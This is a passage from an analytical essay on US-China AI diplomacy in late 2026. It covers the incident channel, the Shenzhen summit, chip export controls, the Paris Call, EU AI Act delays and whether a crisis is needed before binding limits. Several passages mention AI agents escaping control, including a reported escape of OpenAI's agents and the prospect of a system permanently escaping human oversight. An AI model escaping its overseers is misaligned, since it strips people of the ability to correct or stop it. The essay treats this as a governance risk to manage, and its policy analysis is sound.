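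The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident rather than an act of war, which would limit the harm to both countries. But the channel cannot verify compliance, because each government decides what to report, and one that was secretly breaking a limit would not report it.

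On November 10, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security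 risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention a military agreement.

Xi and President Biden made a narrower pledge in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. The agreement Bessent described covers much more, but China has not confirmed it in the same way, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

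There is no public evidence that officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions one, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately or treated the leaders' conversation as the next exchange. By early December, the two governments had published no testing standards, definition of an incident or limit on development.

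The talks have at least given each government some evidence that the other takes the danger seriously. Earlier in September, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and media treated Amodei's warnings as a tactic to help the United States. Each side suspected that people calling for restraint wanted the other to win, which is Aumann's objection to cheap talk. Both governments have since softened their language, but neither has given up anything that a country trying to win the AI race would want to keep.

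### Export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to slow China's progress and protect its own lead. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced AI chip Chinese buyers can get with a license, according to Bessent, and they have ordered few while China develops its own. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

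Export controls can make American restraint safer by lengthening the US lead. A country with a longer lead loses less if its rival keeps racing during a pause, so S rises and restraint requires less trust, as with early warning. The controls may also reduce China's gain from racing alone, because it would have too few chips to take full advantage of an American pause.

The controls also make a shared limit less attractive to China, since it might keep Chinese developers in second place. If this lowers China's payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 3.5, China needs 80 percent confidence, as in the antitrust example. If its payoff from racing alone also falls from 3 to 2.5, it needs 67 percent again. The controls therefore help only if they reduce China's payoff from racing alone by more than they reduce its payoff from mutual restraint.

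These figures leave out the effect on expectations, which may matter more. China cannot easily tell whether the United States wants a longer lead so that it can be careful or dominate. Bessent has given Beijing a reason to suspect that the aim is dominance, since he wants American companies to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In a call on November 6, China expressed serious concern about recent American economic restrictions, according to Yicai's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip rules to test the improvement in relations.

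The controls could also make verification harder in the long run. Other countries can see some of what Chinese developers do when those developers use registered foreign chips or rent them in foreign data centers. They would lose that information if the controls pushed the developers toward Chinese chips in Chinese data centers. This is a strong argument against restricting rented computing power in particular, though it has to be weighed against the risk that a rival would use that power to race.

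The United States could make its intentions clearer by offering to relax certain controls if China accepts inspections and a common limit. Fixed conditions would show that its purpose was safety, and China would gain something from an agreement besides American restraint. But the offer would be hard to believe, because Washington has changed its chip rules several times since 2022 for reasons that had little to do with China's conduct on AI safety.

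### Agreements without the main rivals

Other countries have tried to build wider agreements. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 has the support of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

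On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). So far, the proposal does not commit any government to anything.

| Effort | Who has joined | Main promise | Notable absences |
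|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | To exchange views and report incidents | All other countries |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | None yet | Not applicable |

The Paris Call includes OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or any Chinese company, so it gives these two leading developers little assurance about their closest rivals. The shared alerts could still be valuable, since they would give the signatories common evidence of danger, and other companies could easily join later.

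The United States and China, the two most powerful countries, also disagree about where an agreement should come from. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

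Smaller groups also create suspicion. In mid-November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not be a matter of ideological camps or closed, exclusive circles, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Each of two rival groups could improve safety among its members while convincing outsiders that its purpose is to win. A small group is less threatening if it publishes its conditions for joining and would admit a rival that met them.

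### Whether Europe lowered its standards

Countries may also weaken their own rules for fear that AI companies and investment will go elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, one of the first broad laws on AI, is a useful test because the EU has since delayed some of its rules. The act took effect in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. European lawmakers accepted the later dates in 2026.

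*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, attributes Europe's shift from safety toward competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth. It notes that Britain also promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. This is what one would expect if each government believed the others would not regulate.

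The timetable is weaker evidence than it appears, though. The Commission also argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which would have been a problem even without foreign competition. And the delay did not cover the part of the act that bears most directly on frontier development, its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these rules have required developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

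The EU can risk regulating AI partly because it has few frontier developers to lose. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they are built, so a developer cannot escape it by moving abroad unless it also gives up European customers. Countries that compete to host developers have more reason to undercut one another's rules than countries that mainly buy AI products. Limiting the pace of AI development would be harder than anything the AI Act requires, because the EU would need the cooperation of the governments whose companies are furthest ahead.

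### Whether agreement must wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding cooperation may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. In their view, the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its industry when it can regulate at home, while China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to models and training methods. Better summits would not remove these obstacles, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction damaging, forces governments to decide quickly and weakens those who usually block agreement.

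Past crises give the argument some support. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat it as a warning. They conclude that crises produce better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on intolerable risks, prepare ways to shut down dangerous models and give AI safety institutes emergency powers.

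A crisis would make restraint easier if it convinced both countries that catastrophe was worse than they had thought, because they would then need less trust in each other to hold back. But if each blamed the crisis on the other's recklessness, the trust they had might also fall. An attack by runaway agents would be especially dangerous to trust, because the victim might not know at first whether a government was behind it.

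The worst AI crises might also leave nobody able to respond. The financial system survived 2008, and governments could study the wreckage at Chernobyl, but they might not be able to study an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. Waiting is a reasonable strategy only if smaller accidents come first and governments recognize what they mean.

An accident of this kind happened a few months after the Chatham House paper appeared, when OpenAI's agents escaped. The escape helped bring about talks and an incident channel, similar to the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl, but it did not lead to limits or inspections. This fits the argument that the obstacles are severe, but it could also mean that the accident was too small or that the institutions were not ready.

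The claim that China cannot accept inspections may be too strong. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades, then accepted them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. New leadership and the prospect of removing American missiles from Europe had changed the Soviet position, without any nuclear disaster comparable to the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. China would probably also require something valuable in return.

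### Politics at home and expectations abroad

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders have to reach agreements with foreign governments that they can also defend at home. In AI, each level affects expectations at the other. American opponents of regulation argue that China will race anyway. If they block a law, China sees no American limit and has more reason to race, which then seems to prove the opponents right.

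A simple model, again with only illustrative numbers, shows how a small shift at home can grow as each country reacts to the other. Suppose each country's chance of accepting a binding limit is 10 percent plus four fifths of the other's chance, and each estimates the other's chance correctly. Both chances settle at 50 percent. If an election raises the 10 percent figure to 15 in one country, its own chance rises to about 64 percent and its rival's to about 61. If the same change happens in both, both chances rise to 75 percent. If the figure instead falls to 5 percent in both, both chances drop to 25 percent.

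American politics currently gives Trump reasons both to make deals with China and to avoid them. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who thinks a farm deal with China could help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterms. Chen also expects easier deals of this kind to build trust for harder ones. But concessions on chips have become harder to defend since spying allegations led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement alone, but China would know that his successor could abandon it just as easily.

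China's leaders face fewer obstacles at home, so they can make or reverse a promise more quickly, and foreigners see less of the debate that might warn them of a change. Independent inspections would therefore be especially valuable for judging Chinese promises. An American law would reassure China most if a future president could not suspend it alone. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before their countries' trade truce expires on January 10.
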